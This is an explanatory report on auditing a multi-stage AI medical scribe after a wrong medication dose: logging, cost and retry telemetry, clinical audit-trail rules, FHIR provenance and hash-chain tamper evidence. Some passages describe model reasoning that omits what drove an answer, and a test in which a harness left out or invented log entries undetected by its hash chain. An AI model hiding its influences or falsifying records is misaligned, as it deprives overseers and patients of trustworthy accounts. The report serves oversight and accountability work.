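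The program that Chen and colleagues placed in front of the model avoids this because it copies each request as it is sent to the model. But it records only what passes through it. Wang notes that planning, retrieval and tool use inside an application need their own logging. In the scribe, the code that parses stage 2's reply would also need its own logging, as would stage 4 if it were an ordinary script.

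Many programs also overwrite intermediate values, so only the latest version remains. Hyperscribe can revise a chart entry, such as a dose, in a later round. If the log overwrote the earlier entry, it would show the final dose but not the round in which the dose changed. The safe practice is to add a new record for each change and leave the old one unchanged.

Trace identifiers can get lost when one stage hands work to another. The stages may run on different machines, and the code that passes on the work also has to pass on the identifier. If stage 2 puts its instruction in a queue without the identifier, stage 3 starts a new trace. The log then contains two fragments that both look normal. Someone has to match them by time, and may join fragments from different patients if two visits end in the same second.

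OpenTelemetry also allows logging tools to truncate long messages, which is reasonable for monitoring but can mislead an investigator. If the patient mentions her current dose near the end of a 40-minute visit and the log drops that part of the transcript, stage 2 will appear to have received only the old dose. The investigator may then blame the code that prepared the input for an error the model made.

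### Can a model's written reasoning explain its mistake?

Many models write out some reasoning before they answer. If stage 2 used such a model, its reasoning might read, "The patient takes lisinopril. The dose mentioned is 20 mg." An investigator might conclude that the model overlooked the second number.

This conclusion is uncertain because the reasoning is another output of the model and may omit what influenced the answer. Researchers call reasoning "faithful" if it reflects the factors that determined the answer. They can test this by adding a hint to a question, confirming that the hint changes the model's answer, and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. A model can follow the hint without mentioning it, so the 10 mg dose could have affected stage 2's answer even if the reasoning didn't mention it.

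If the reasoning did mention 10 mg, the investigator would know that the number had reached the model, but the complete input shows this more directly. An explanation requested afterward is even weaker evidence than the reasoning. If an engineer asks the model why it chose 20 mg, the question triggers a new call, in which the model reads the transcript and its old answer and writes a reason that fits them.

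A model's full reasoning may not be available, because some providers return only a summary. OpenTelemetry has a field for the number of reasoning tokens, which records the length of the reasoning but not its content.

Chen and colleagues argue that Who&When's logs mainly lack the context of each decision, rather than the reasoning behind it. The logs may include pieces of reasoning, but they leave out the exact instructions and message history that each agent received. The experiment supports recording each agent's inputs, but it didn't compare logs with and without written reasoning, so it can't show how much the reasoning would add.

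A stage's intermediate outputs are better evidence than a model's explanation of itself, because the next stage uses them. When Shah and colleagues credit Hyperscribe with "explicit intermediate reasoning", they mean the outputs of its stages. They kept reasoning models out of the live pipeline because they were too slow and their timing was hard to predict.

Written reasoning is still worth keeping as a source of hypotheses. If it includes "The dose mentioned is 20 mg," an investigator can delete the old dose from the transcript, rerun stage 2 and see whether it writes 10 mg.

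## What per-stage cost, time and retries reveal

Software can compare the token counts, times and attempts of all requests, even when there are too many to read in full. A stage that costs three times as much as usual is worth checking, even if its output seems normal.

Per-stage cost is what one stage spends on one request, over all its attempts:

*stage cost = sum over attempts of (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) + tool and transcription charges*

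Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write, and providers usually charge more for output than for input. For example, if a stage reads 9,000 tokens at $3 per million and writes 1,500 at $15 per million, one attempt costs $0.027 + $0.0225 = $0.0495. If a format check rejects the first two replies and accepts the third, the three attempts cost $0.1485, but the final output still looks normal.

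The cost rises further if the program sends each rejected reply back to the model with a request to fix it. The second attempt then uses at least 10,500 input tokens and the third at least 12,000, which brings the total to at least $0.162.

Many providers also charge less for cached input, which is text they have recently processed and stored. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calculated the cost of Claude Sonnet 4.5 using separate prices for new input, cache writes, cache reads and output. A log should keep the token count for each category and the price at the time. If it has only the total in dollars, a price cut looks like a change in the stage's behavior.

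### Faults that change the numbers

| Fault | Sign in the record | Possible harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed output | Several attempts, with a rejected reply in each but the last | The format check is too strict |
| Growing context | Input tokens rise from round to round | The visit is long |
| Loop | The same call repeats with the same input | The software is waiting for a result |
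| Truncation | Output stops exactly at its limit, or input is too short for the recording | The patient said little |
| Fallback to another model | The model that answered is not the one requested | A general model name pointed to a new version |

Context grows because each call may include text from earlier steps. *TokenCast* (2026) explains that one long output therefore enlarges the input to every later call. Bai and colleagues found that when Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as a coding agent, reading old context from the cache was the largest cost in every phase, despite its low price per token. Hyperscribe also passes commands from earlier rounds to later ones, so its input should grow somewhat during a visit, and a sudden jump would be more suspicious than gradual growth.

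*Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026) describes how engineers used such records. Retrieved logs took up most of the model's context, and the engineers cut this part by about 80% by keeping only timestamps and messages. Live monitoring during development also helped them find repeated tool calls and agents making no progress toward a report.

A loop can run up costs without causing an error message. *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a question-answering system that searched twice for the same information about an Audre Lorde poem and then repeatedly reopened the same web pages. Every call succeeded, but the run never produced an answer. It used 11,749 tokens, 44% more than the average for questions at that level of difficulty.

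Unusually low token counts can also be a sign of trouble. If stage 2 of the scribe receives only 500 tokens for a 40-minute visit, most of the transcript is missing. In *SREGym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents repair failing computer systems, one agent often ran out of time and used fewer tokens when the researchers added distracting faults.

The output may also look normal when another model takes over. *Fallbacks*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, Inspect, describes how this works with Anthropic's Claude 5 models. The models' safety classifiers can decline a request, and developers can choose to have another Claude model answer it. Inspect records both the requested model and the one that answered. Without a record of the model that answered, an investigator might blame a prompt for mistakes that began when a different model took over.

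Cost estimates can be lower than the bill when a fallback model answers a request. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the company charges for some requests that it blocks before any output, depending on which classifier blocked them. The fallback model's response doesn't include which classifier blocked the original request, so Inspect leaves these blocked attempts out of its estimate.

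### Setting a baseline

Normal ranges for time, output tokens and attempts are more useful when calculated from each stage's past requests, grouped by input length. A single cost limit for all visits would flag long visits and miss faults in short ones. If stage 2 normally writes 100 to 300 tokens for a ten-minute visit, replies of 10 or 1,500 tokens are both unusual. The ranges need to be recalculated when the model or prompt changes.

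The normal range of costs may be wide. Bai and colleagues had eight models attempt 500 programming problems four times each. When the same model repeated a problem, its most expensive run cost on average about twice as much as its cheapest, and some runs used up to 30 times as many tokens as others on the same task. These agents choose their own next steps, so a pipeline with fixed stages probably varies less.

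Delays are easier to notice in the timing of a single operation than in a span that covers several. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) planted faults in five multi-agent applications and compared each faulty run with a normal run on the same input. When they delayed a tool's response by about 15 seconds, the tool's span grew by a median of 15.0 seconds. When they added the same delay to requests from one agent to another, the spans ranged from 3 seconds shorter to 26 seconds longer than in the normal runs. Those spans also included the second agent's work, which varied in length.

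The researchers also tested whether seeing the normal run helped language models identify the fault. It increased how often Qwen3-14B included the right fault in its top three guesses, by 55 percentage points for oversized context and 35 points for slow tools. For corrupted tool outputs, it made the models' results 5 to 15 points worse. Comparing size or duration cannot detect a plausible wrong value, because it differs from the right one in meaning.

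### Hyperscribe's time, errors and cost

Shah and colleagues report that Hyperscribe took a median of 8.1 seconds per audio segment to get from instruction detection to finished commands. Instruction detection alone took a median of 5.9 seconds, and more than 16.3 seconds in 5% of cases. Transcription took a median of 1.1 seconds and speaker identification 1.6.

A 16-second detection may be normal for a complex visit. Hyperscribe makes one model call to find the instructions in a simple visit, but in a complex visit it searches for them separately by section of the note. The delay could also come from a retry or a slow provider. An investigator would need the number of calls and attempts to tell these causes apart.

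The timings come from live use, but the error rates come from experiments with seven versions of Hyperscribe. In those experiments, 6.6% of attempts to generate a note hit at least one error, usually a reply in an unexpected format or a value of the wrong type. Retries resolved 94.2% of the errors, and Shah and colleagues report an effective completion rate of 99.6%. That rate is consistent with the other two figures, since the unrecovered 5.8% of 6.6% is about 0.4%.

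A completed note can still be wrong or leave things out. The 99.6% covers all seven versions, although the first four scored much lower for quality than the last three.

Each note used between 37,000 and 44,000 prompt tokens and between 10,000 and 13,000 output tokens, depending on the provider. Generating about 57,000 notes cost about $15,000, or 26 cents per note. Hyperscribe labels every model call with its stage, so the company could calculate the cost of each stage. But the paper reports latency by stage and token use only per note, so a reader cannot tell whether the slowest stage is also the most expensive.

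In the sixth version, the team sent simpler stages to smaller models, which cut costs by an estimated 20–30%. Token counts stayed about the same, so the saving came from lower prices. Many more retries should have raised the token counts, if those counts include rejected replies. The median quality score was 94.8%, compared with 94.7% before. But the scores are for whole notes, so a stage could have become slightly worse without visibly changing the median.

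### How retries hide a failing stage

Retries can keep the completion rate high while a stage gets much worse. If a stage returns malformed output 10% of the time and the program allows three retries, all four attempts fail in 0.01% of requests, assuming the attempts are independent. If a model update then triples the failure rate to 30%, all four attempts fail in 0.8% of requests.

| | Before the update | After the update |
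|---|---|---|
| First attempt succeeds | 90% | 70% |
| Request completes | 99.99% | 99.2% |
| Average number of attempts | 1.11 | 1.42 |

Someone who watches only the completion rate may not notice the difference, but it shows clearly in the first-attempt success rate, and the stage's cost rises by about 28%. The team needs to calculate its baseline before the update, because one calculated afterward would make the extra retries look normal.

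Retrying works best on faults that go away on their own. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) discusses tools that return wrong data without an error message. In one benchmark, ToolMaze, half of these faults affect only the first call, so any retry clears them. Retrying didn't help with lasting faults, and it repeated actions such as bookings and payments. If stage 4 of the scribe resent an entry because the chart software was slow to confirm it, the patient's chart could list the same drug twice.

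The pattern of failed attempts can help narrow down the cause. If a stage fails four times with the same error, its input or code is a likely cause. If it succeeds on the second attempt, a brief outage or the model's randomness is more likely.

### Why the expensive stage may not be the faulty one

In the lisinopril case, generating the wrong dose cost no more than generating the right one would have, so even a perfect cost baseline could not have exposed the error.

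Cost can also draw attention to the wrong stage. If stage 2 had left the dose out of its instruction, stage 3 might have failed its format check several times before inventing a dose. The extra cost would be in stage 3, but the first error would be in stage 2. An investigator can use cost records to decide where to start reading, but needs the inputs and outputs to establish the cause.

*Tokenomics* (Salim, Latendresse and colleagues, 2026) measured token use in ChatDev, a system that writes software by having language models play the roles of a software company's staff. Over 30 tasks, code review used an average of 59.4% of the tokens, while writing the first version of the code used 8.6%. Review may use so many tokens because the agents keep sending each other the full code, or because the first version contains many mistakes. Token counts alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is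 right. The paper leaves the relationship between token use and types of failure to future work.

*Where Do the Tokens Go?* (2026) compares token use with failures in agents that search for security flaws. In 200 runs, finding and understanding the relevant code used 43.1% of the tokens, while reasoning about the flaw and how to trigger it used 17.3% but accounted for more of the failures.

Other records without content have similar limits. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tested five language models on traces of simulated workflows, some of which had updated the wrong record because of an earlier mistake. When the traces contained only metadata, such as the type and status of each event, the models almost always recognized a failed run but found the step where the error began in at most 0.5% of cases. With the full trace, they found it in 33.8% to 97.2% of cases, depending on the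 model. The metadata did not include token counts or real timings, but these would have helped little, because the mistake was a wrong reference in an otherwise normal step. The failed runs were easy to recognize because a final check had caught the failures. The scribe had no such check.

### Do unusual costs predict failures?

The evidence is limited, and most of it comes from agents rather than fixed pipelines. Li and colleagues ran their question-answering system on 165 tasks, and 67 runs ended without a usable answer. Failure had a correlation of 0.391 with the share of tool calls that returned errors and only 0.267 with total tokens, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

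Warnings about specific patterns, such as loops and unproductive searches, correlated more strongly with failure, at 0.550. They appeared in 56 of the 67 failed runs, but also in 27 of the 98 usable ones. Part of this correlation is built in, because the system could end a run for looping. A run could also count as usable even if its answer was wrong. A language model checked 30 of the usable answers and judged only 12 to be right.

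Longer runs may fail more often because their tasks are harder. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that failed runs of coding agents were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found the same pattern for every agent it studied, but the pattern reversed when it compared different agents on the same task. Those that solved it averaged 44.0 steps, and those that failed averaged 39.6. Differences between the agents complicate this comparison, because stronger agents spent more of their steps checking their work.

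*SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long programming tasks, also ranked runs by token use within each task. The fifth of runs that used the fewest tokens passed 11.3% of the time, and the fifth that used the most passed 8.3%. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy rose modestly from a model's cheapest run on a problem to its second cheapest, then leveled off. The costliest runs repeatedly viewed and edited the same files, which suggests that repeated actions are more informative than total cost.

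Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, show that mixing easy and hard tasks can make a failure predictor's score misleading. They measured predictions by AUROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one, so guessing scores 0.5. In their example, an agent solved one programming task in nine of ten runs and another in one of ten. A predictor that knows only these failure rates scores 0.9 over all 20 runs, although it cannot tell which runs of either task will fail.

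They then tested predictors that used message length, repeated actions, errors and other features of a run in progress. On 80,036 runs of one coding agent, the predictors' score for runs of the same task by the same model rose from 0.517 after two turns to 0.653 after twenty. On 67,074 runs of another agent, it stayed at about 0.5.

Failed conversations can be longer than successful ones in one domain and shorter in another. When Naagarajan and Streif used conversation length to predict failure, they got an AUROC of 0.740 for airline customer service and 0.456 for retail, where failed conversations were slightly shorter.

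Like a hard programming task, a visit about ten drugs costs more for a scribe to process and creates more chances for a mistake. Comparing visits of similar length removes only part of this effect, because a short visit can also be complicated. A team could test its cost warnings by asking clinicians to check a random sample of notes from similar visits, some with warnings and some without, without telling them which notes had warnings.

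## What an audit trail must show in clinical use

When a wrong entry reaches a patient's chart, the hospital's patient safety office needs to know which stage failed, how that version of the software came into use, and whether it has affected anyone else.

| Question | Record needed | In the lisinopril case |
|---|---|---|
| What did the system hear and read? | The recording and each stage's complete input | Both doses reached stage 2, and the chart's 10 mg reached stage 4 |
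| What did it propose? | The draft and the intermediate outputs | 20 mg, from stage 2 onward |
| What did the clinician change or accept? | The draft and the signed version, with times | The doctor signed 20 mg |
| Which version was live? | Dated versions of models, prompts and settings | Version 12 of the medication prompt |
| Who approved it? | A name, a date, the permitted use and the evidence | Whoever released version 12, and the tests they relied on |
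| Which other patients did it affect? | The same records for all visits, in searchable form | Other visits where version 12 handled a patient with two doses |

The last question is the hardest to answer because it concerns visits that nobody has complained about. If the vendor kept traces only for runs with errors or long delays, most of those visits would have no trace.

### The NoteAssist scenario

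*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a fictional assistant, NoteAssist, that drafts visit summaries and follow-up plans for primary care clinicians. The health system's clinical leaders review the test results and approve a limited rollout in adult primary care, on the understanding that clinicians will check every draft. Several months later, the patient safety office notices a cluster of late follow-ups on abnormal lab results or scans. In many of these cases, the clinician had used NoteAssist.

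This alone is weak evidence against NoteAssist. If clinicians use it in 80% of visits, about 80% of the delays will involve it even if it does no harm. The office needs to compare the rate of delays in similar visits with and without the software.

The safety team in the scenario considers whether NoteAssist left out recommendations, stretched old templates to cover new cases or encouraged clinicians to rely on its default plans. A full audit trail could help distinguish these explanations. If NoteAssist left something out, the abnormal result would be in its input but not in its draft. If a template caused the problem, patients with different results would have nearly identical plans, perhaps starting on the day someone changed the template. If clinicians relied too much on the defaults, they would have accepted poor plans with few edits.

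The audit trail might also show that the model was not at fault, in which case retraining NoteAssist would not fix the problem. For example, a lab result may have arrived after the visit, too late to be included in the input, or a clinician may have deleted a correct recommendation from the draft.

Ojewale and colleagues list the records the team would need, including which version was live, the prompt templates and settings over time, how often clinicians accepted drafts with minimal edits, and the approvals for expanding from early adopters to wider use. In many organizations, these details are spread across vendor documents, software settings and emails.

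To protect privacy, Ojewale and colleagues prefer to keep only metadata in the trail, with references to fuller logs stored elsewhere. Metadata could show that the delays began in the week of a template change, but not whether a particular draft omitted a result, so the fuller logs must still exist when the review begins. They also caution that a trail establishes the order of events but not their causes, and that it does not replace a review of the patients' charts.

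### Access, production and approval

People use "audit trail" for three kinds of records. An access log shows who opened a patient's data and when, which helps a hospital catch an employee who looks up a neighbor. A production trace shows how the software produced an output. An approval record shows who allowed a version into use, for which patients and on what evidence.

In the lisinopril case, the access log might show that the scribe's software account read the chart at 10:42. Only the production trace would show that stage 2 had both doses and selected the old one. The approval record might show that someone released version 12 without testing it on patients whose dose had changed, which could explain why nobody caught the fault earlier.

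In the United States, most legal duties to keep logs concern access to data and changes to it. A hospital with an excellent access log may therefore still be unable to trace the source of a wrong dose.

### HIPAA

HIPAA is the main US law on health information privacy. Its Security Rule applies to "covered entities", such as insurers and most hospitals and clinics, and to their "business associates", which handle patient data for them. A company that runs an AI scribe for a hospital would normally be a business associate.

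The rule's audit controls standard, 45 CFR 164.312(b), requires these organizations to have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems that contain or use electronic patient data. The rule also requires them to review audit logs and access reports regularly, according to eCFR's *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information*, which gives the text as of June 2026. The standard does not list the events to record, and the rule lets organizations take their size, costs and risks into account. The rule does not mention model versions, prompts or intermediate outputs.

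The US Department of Health and Human Services' *January 2017 cyber newsletter* describes the main purpose of audit trails as recording activity by users and application processes. An AI scribe that reads a chart is such a process, so the hospital should expect a log to show its access, but not necessarily the reasons for what it then wrote.

HIPAA's audit controls also apply to the system that stores the pipeline's traces, even when HIPAA doesn't require those traces. Saved transcripts and instructions contain patient data, so this system needs its own access log.

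HIPAA's six-year retention rule, in section 164.316(b), covers written policies and procedures, and written records of any action, activity or assessment that the Security Rule requires an organization to document. The period starts when the organization creates the document or when the document was last in effect, whichever is later. A policy on log review clearly falls under this rule. The text does not mention raw system logs, and the standard on audit controls sets no retention period, although many people believe that HIPAA requires organizations to keep audit logs for six years. Some organizations keep their logs that long to be safe, but a hospital should not assume that its scribe vendor does the same with traces.

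The HIPAA changes that HHS finalized in November 2026 concern care coordination and patients' rights to their information. They amend the separate Privacy Rule, as Alder (2026) reports in *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update*.

### Certification of US health record software

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, runs a voluntary certification program for health record software. Developers who seek certification must meet its criteria, and hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programs. A scribe sold as a separate product may not be certified.

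ONC's *Auditable events and tamper resistance* (2025) requires that certified software be unable to change, overwrite or delete its audit log, and be able to detect whether someone has altered it. ONC clarifies that the log must support "forensic reconstruction of the sequence of changes to a patient's chart". For the lisinopril entry, such a log should show that 10 mg became 20 mg, when it changed and under which account. It would contain nothing about the first three stages, which ran before the chart changed.

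ONC proposed removing these criteria. Its *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* lists 34 for removal, including all 13 on privacy and security. The final rule, from October 2026, removed only 14 and kept every privacy and security requirement, according to Gayed (2026) in *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*.

The same final rule drops two requirements for decision support. From January 2025, certified software with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to give users 31 "source attributes". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that these covered who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, its data and its validation. Developers also had to apply risk management to these tools. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) states that most of the rule takes effect 60 days after publication, which is December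 27, 2026.

The change makes it harder to approve a tool but no harder to trace an error, because the source attributes described a tool in general and recorded nothing about individual patients. They applied only to tools that a developer supplied as part of a certified product, according to ONC's *Decision support interventions*, so a hospital that bought a scribe separately could not count on receiving them. A committee that wants this information now has to ask the vendor for it, preferably in the contract.

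### When a scribe is a medical device in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software if it is a medical device. Federal law excludes from that definition software for administrative support and certain software for patient records that is not intended to interpret the records for diagnosis or treatment. An AI scribe that only turns a conversation into a note for the doctor to check generally falls outside device law.

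A scribe that recommends a diagnosis or a dose becomes decision support, which is exempt from device regulation only under further conditions. One is that the clinician can independently review the basis for the recommendation. Xu (2026), in *From "assistant" to "autonomous"*, argues that language models cannot meet this condition because their explanations are unreliable and their citations may be invented or may not support the claim. The FDA has not adopted Xu's reading as a general rule.

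The boundary depends mainly on what the maker intends the software to do. NoteAssist's developers present it as a documentation aid, but it also suggests follow-up plans, which puts it closer to the boundary than a tool that only transcribes.

FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that manufacturers plan how they will control changes to a model, monitor its performance and inform users about updates. Cybersecurity guidance recommends logging security events. These recommendations are not binding, but separate rules require manufacturers to keep design and complaint records and to report deaths and serious injuries. Investigators can use these records to learn which version was on the market and whether there were similar complaints. None of the rules or recommendations includes a general requirement to keep each pipeline stage's output for each patient.

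### European rules

The EU AI Act comes closer to requiring a production trace. Under Article 12, a high-risk AI system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after release, and monitoring its operation.

Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop a system or market it under their own name, to keep the automatic logs that are under their control. Article 26(6) places a similar duty on deployers, such as hospitals. Both require the logs to be kept for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise. If the vendor stores all the logs on its own servers, the hospital may have none under its control. Six months is also short for a safety review. In the NoteAssist scenario, the office noticed the delays several months after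 the rollout, so a hospital that kept logs only for the minimum period might have lost those from the first visits.

Under the Act, medical AI is normally high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an independent body to assess it. The Act also lists some high-risk uses separately, including emergency patient triage. Xu writes that the Act classifies AI intended for medical use as high-risk, which is too broad.

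Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that only stores or transmits information is not a device. Software that provides information for decisions on diagnosis or treatment usually belongs to class IIa or higher, which requires independent assessment. A plain transcription tool would therefore normally fall outside both laws, while a tool that proposes treatment would probably fall under both. Scribes that summarize are harder to classify, because summarizing involves selecting the facts a doctor will later rely on.

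As of December 2026, the AI Act's logging duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act set August 2, 2027, as the start date for AI in regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing it to August 2028 at the latest.

The Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents. They must also keep technical documentation for at least 10 years after the last device goes on the market, or 15 for implants. This documentation describes the product and how the manufacturer tested it, so it can help establish what a version was supposed to do, but it does not record what the software did for a particular patient.

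None of these US or EU rules expressly requires logs of intermediate outputs. A regulator could argue that a multi-stage system cannot meet the aims of Article 12 without such logs, but the text does not settle this. A hospital that wants to trace errors to a particular stage should specify in its contract which outputs the vendor will keep, for how long, and how quickly the vendor must provide them.

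### Carrying the records in FHIR

An investigator may need records from a scribe vendor, a model provider and a hospital, and their formats probably differ. FHIR, a standard from the health data organization HL7, could provide a common format. It divides health data into structured records called "resources", which describe things such as a patient, a medication or a piece of software.

Two resources are particularly useful for an audit trail. AuditEvent records who or what performed an action, when, on which data and with what outcome. Provenance records the sources a piece of data came from and the people or software that produced it, and can also hold a digital signature.

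| Fact in the lisinopril case | How FHIR could represent it |
|---|---|
| The scribe read the chart | An AuditEvent with the scribe as the agent, the chart data as the entity and "read" as the action |
| Stage 2 wrote its instruction from the transcript | A Provenance record with the instruction as the target, the transcript as the source and stage 2 as the agent |
| Stage 2 ran on a particular model version | A Device resource for the software, with its version, to which the Provenance record refers |
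| The doctor signed the entry | A Provenance record with the medication entry as the target, the doctor as the agent and a signature |

An investigator could follow the Provenance records backward from the dose in the chart to the field from stage 3, then to the instruction and the transcript. This works only if the pipeline saves each intermediate output in a form that a record can reference. A Provenance record that links the final entry directly to the recording would be valid FHIR but would omit the stages in between.

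The two resources have no standard fields for a prompt version, a temperature setting or a token count. A team could add extensions for these, or store the trace identifier in the FHIR record and leave the technical details in an OpenTelemetry trace. The second option seems better, because token counts are of little use in hospital software. Neither resource is well suited to recording a committee's approval of a software version, because that approval concerns many patients at once.

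### Proposals for clinical traceability

Xu proposes a Clinical Algorithmic Audit Trail, a protected log of every "clinically consequential" interaction with a language model. It would contain at least five kinds of information:

- the versions of the model and of the collection of documents it searches;
- the documents it retrieved;
- the prompt and the exact output;
- an estimate of the model's uncertainty, where available;
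- whether the clinician approved, changed or rejected the output, how long the review took and any reason given for an override.

The same paper uses an invented case to show how these records might help. An 82-year-old patient who weighs 58 kg and has poor kidney function needs apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots. The patient meets all three criteria for a reduced dose of 2.5 mg twice a day, though two would be enough. The model reads the patient's data correctly but recommends 5 mg and cites a guideline that does not exist. The doctor approves the dose, and the patient has a severe bleed.

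The prompt record would show that the patient's data arrived intact, which rules out the extraction stage. The retrieval record would show what the search returned. If it returned the correct dosing rule, the model failed to apply it. If it returned nothing useful, the search may be the first stage that failed, although the model should still not have invented a guideline.

For children, Xu wants the log to include the information that determines a dose, such as weight, age and kidney function. An investigator could then determine whether the model misread a baby's weight or invented a dosing rule.

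Xu's proposal covers only interactions with language models, so it could miss an error by a speech recognizer or by the code that parses a reply. It also recommends storing prompts in tokenized or hashed form where feasible. A hash can confirm that a text has not changed, but investigators cannot read a dose from it. They would need the original text, which Xu would make available under stricter conditions.

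Xu proposes keeping the records for as long as medical records are kept, which the paper puts at 7 to 30 years depending on the jurisdiction and the patient's age. This is far longer than the AI Act's six months and would suit slow safety reviews better, but it would be expensive. No hospital has tested the proposal, and Xu has not yet consulted clinicians, hospitals or developers about it in a structured way.

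In *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support*, Alu and Oluwadare (2026) propose a log that would also record every update to the medical knowledge base, so that a reviewer could see which guidelines the system had on a given day. Without this history, an investigator might blame a model for ignoring a guideline added a month later. The framework is a design without a prototype.

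In *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation*, Alu, Oluwadare and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 synthetic patients, with a built-in difference between men and women in the risk of returning to the hospital, and trained two simple prediction models. They then used logs of the predictions to measure whether each model was equally good at identifying the men and women who would return. The gap between men and women was 25.6 percentage points for one model and 5.5 for the other, and only the first was statistically significant. Calculating these gaps requires only the predictions, the outcomes and each patient's sex, so the test provides little evidence about whether a detailed trail helps locate a fault.

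The best-tested of these methods is ClinTrace, which links each sentence of a clinical summary to the source sentences that support it. The method, from Yan, Nguyen and colleagues' *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026), uses the model's attention weights, which determine how much each part of the input contributes as the model processes text. For every word fragment in the summary, ClinTrace finds the source sentence with the most attention. It then cites a source sentence for a summary sentence if enough of the summary sentence's fragments are matched to it.

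In tests, ClinTrace's citations had F1 scores of over 92% for radiology reports and 88% for conversations from online medical consultations. F1 combines the share of citations that are correct with the share of correct sources that the method finds.

ClinTrace also flags sentences whose attention is spread thinly across the source, since the model may have made them up. This signal had an AUROC of 0.77 with a medical model but only 0.59 with a general-purpose model (guessing scores 0.5). Withholding the 20% of the medical model's output with the weakest support raised the share of faithful sentences from 61.7% to 72.6%, which still left more than a quarter of the remaining sentences unfaithful to the source.

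For the lisinopril error, ClinTrace might produce a correct citation without raising a warning, because "Currently 20 mg" has an obvious source in the patient's words, "I used to take 20 milligrams." The citation would help a doctor who clicked it and read the full sentence, but the strong link would make the mistake look well supported. The method also works only within a single model call. In a pipeline, it would trace stage 3's dose to stage 2's instruction, and the team would need a separate link from there to the transcript. Many commercial providers do not give customers access to attention weights.

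### Does an audit trail shift blame to the doctor?

A log of what clinicians accept and how long they take can become evidence against them. If the trail shows that the doctor signed the lisinopril entry after four seconds, a manager or a lawyer can understand that figure immediately, whereas finding out what went wrong in stage 2 takes technical work. The doctor's legal position is already weak. In the apixaban case, Xu writes, current legal doctrine would hold the physician primarily liable for not checking the invented guideline.

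However, a doctor without an audit trail may be worse off, because their signature is then the clearest evidence of who was responsible. A production trace could show that the error came from stage 2 and that stage 4 gave no warning. In Xu's proposal, courts could use such records to divide responsibility among the model's developer, the hospital, the record software's vendor and the local team that configured the system.

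Xu also distinguishes formal review, where the workflow merely includes an approval step, from meaningful review, where the clinician has the time, information and competence to judge the output and does not approve almost everything by habit. If clinicians accept more than 95% of a system's recommendations, Xu proposes examining whether the system is in practice acting without human review. More liability could then move to the developer.

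The acceptance rate alone is a poor measure of how carefully doctors review drafts. If 97% of a scribe's drafts are correct, careful doctors will accept about 97% of them. Measuring how often doctors catch drafts that later turn out to be wrong would be more informative. Review time is also ambiguous, since a doctor may remember the visit well enough to check a short entry in four seconds, or may leave a note open during a phone call. Xu describes the 95% threshold as provisional and calls for experiments to calibrate it.

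An audit trail can protect doctors only if they can obtain it. Xu would give the hospital custody of the records, let developers see records about their own models, and give regulators and courts access through existing legal procedures. The proposal gives no direct right of access to the doctor who signed the entry, so the hospital would control the evidence in a dispute with that doctor. Ojewale and colleagues warn that logs should not legitimize surveillance of workers, and they want access to the logs to be auditable too. It would be fairer to let doctors see the full trace of any entry they signed, including the stages that ran before the draft reached them.

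## Protecting the log against tampering and disclosure

If a patient sues over the lisinopril dose, the scribe's vendor has a reason to alter the log. Changing the drafted dose from 20 mg to 10 mg would make the error look like the doctor's. The log also needs protection from unauthorized readers, because the transcripts investigators use to find faults contain private medical information.

### How a hash chain works

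A hash function turns any text into a short string called a digest. The same text always gives the same digest, and with a secure function nobody can practically find a second text that matches it. In a hash chain, each record's digest covers both its own content and the digest of the record before it:

*digest of record n = hash(content of record n, digest of record n − 1)*

Three records from the visit might look like this. The digests are invented and shortened.

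| Record | Content | Previous digest | Own digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:42:07, transcript sent to stage 2 | 0000 | 3fa1 |
| 2 | 10:42:14, draft entry: lisinopril 20 mg | 3fa1 | 7be2 |
| 3 | 11:05:30, doctor signed: lisinopril 20 mg | 7be2 | c94d |

Suppose someone at the vendor changes record 2 to 10 mg. An auditor who recomputes its digest from the new content and 3fa1 might get 58d0 instead of 7be2, which reveals the edit. If the person also changes record 2's digest to 58d0, record 3 still lists 7be2 as the previous digest, so the two records no longer match. To hide the edit, they would also have to recompute the digest of every later record.

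### What the chain cannot detect

Someone who controls the whole file can rewrite its chain with a short program. The new chain is valid, and nothing inside the file distinguishes it from the original.

Removing the newest records is even easier. If the culprit deletes record 3, records 1 and 2 still form a valid chain. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, call this a truncation attack and point out that an intruder would want to delete the entries made just before the break-in. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tried editing and deleting single records at ten positions in a log of 10,000 records. A plain chain revealed the change at every position except the last record.

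A hash chain also cannot show that a record was true or complete when the software wrote it. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hearsay* with a harness, the program that runs an agent and writes its log. They made the harness leave out a model's reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others. The log's hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

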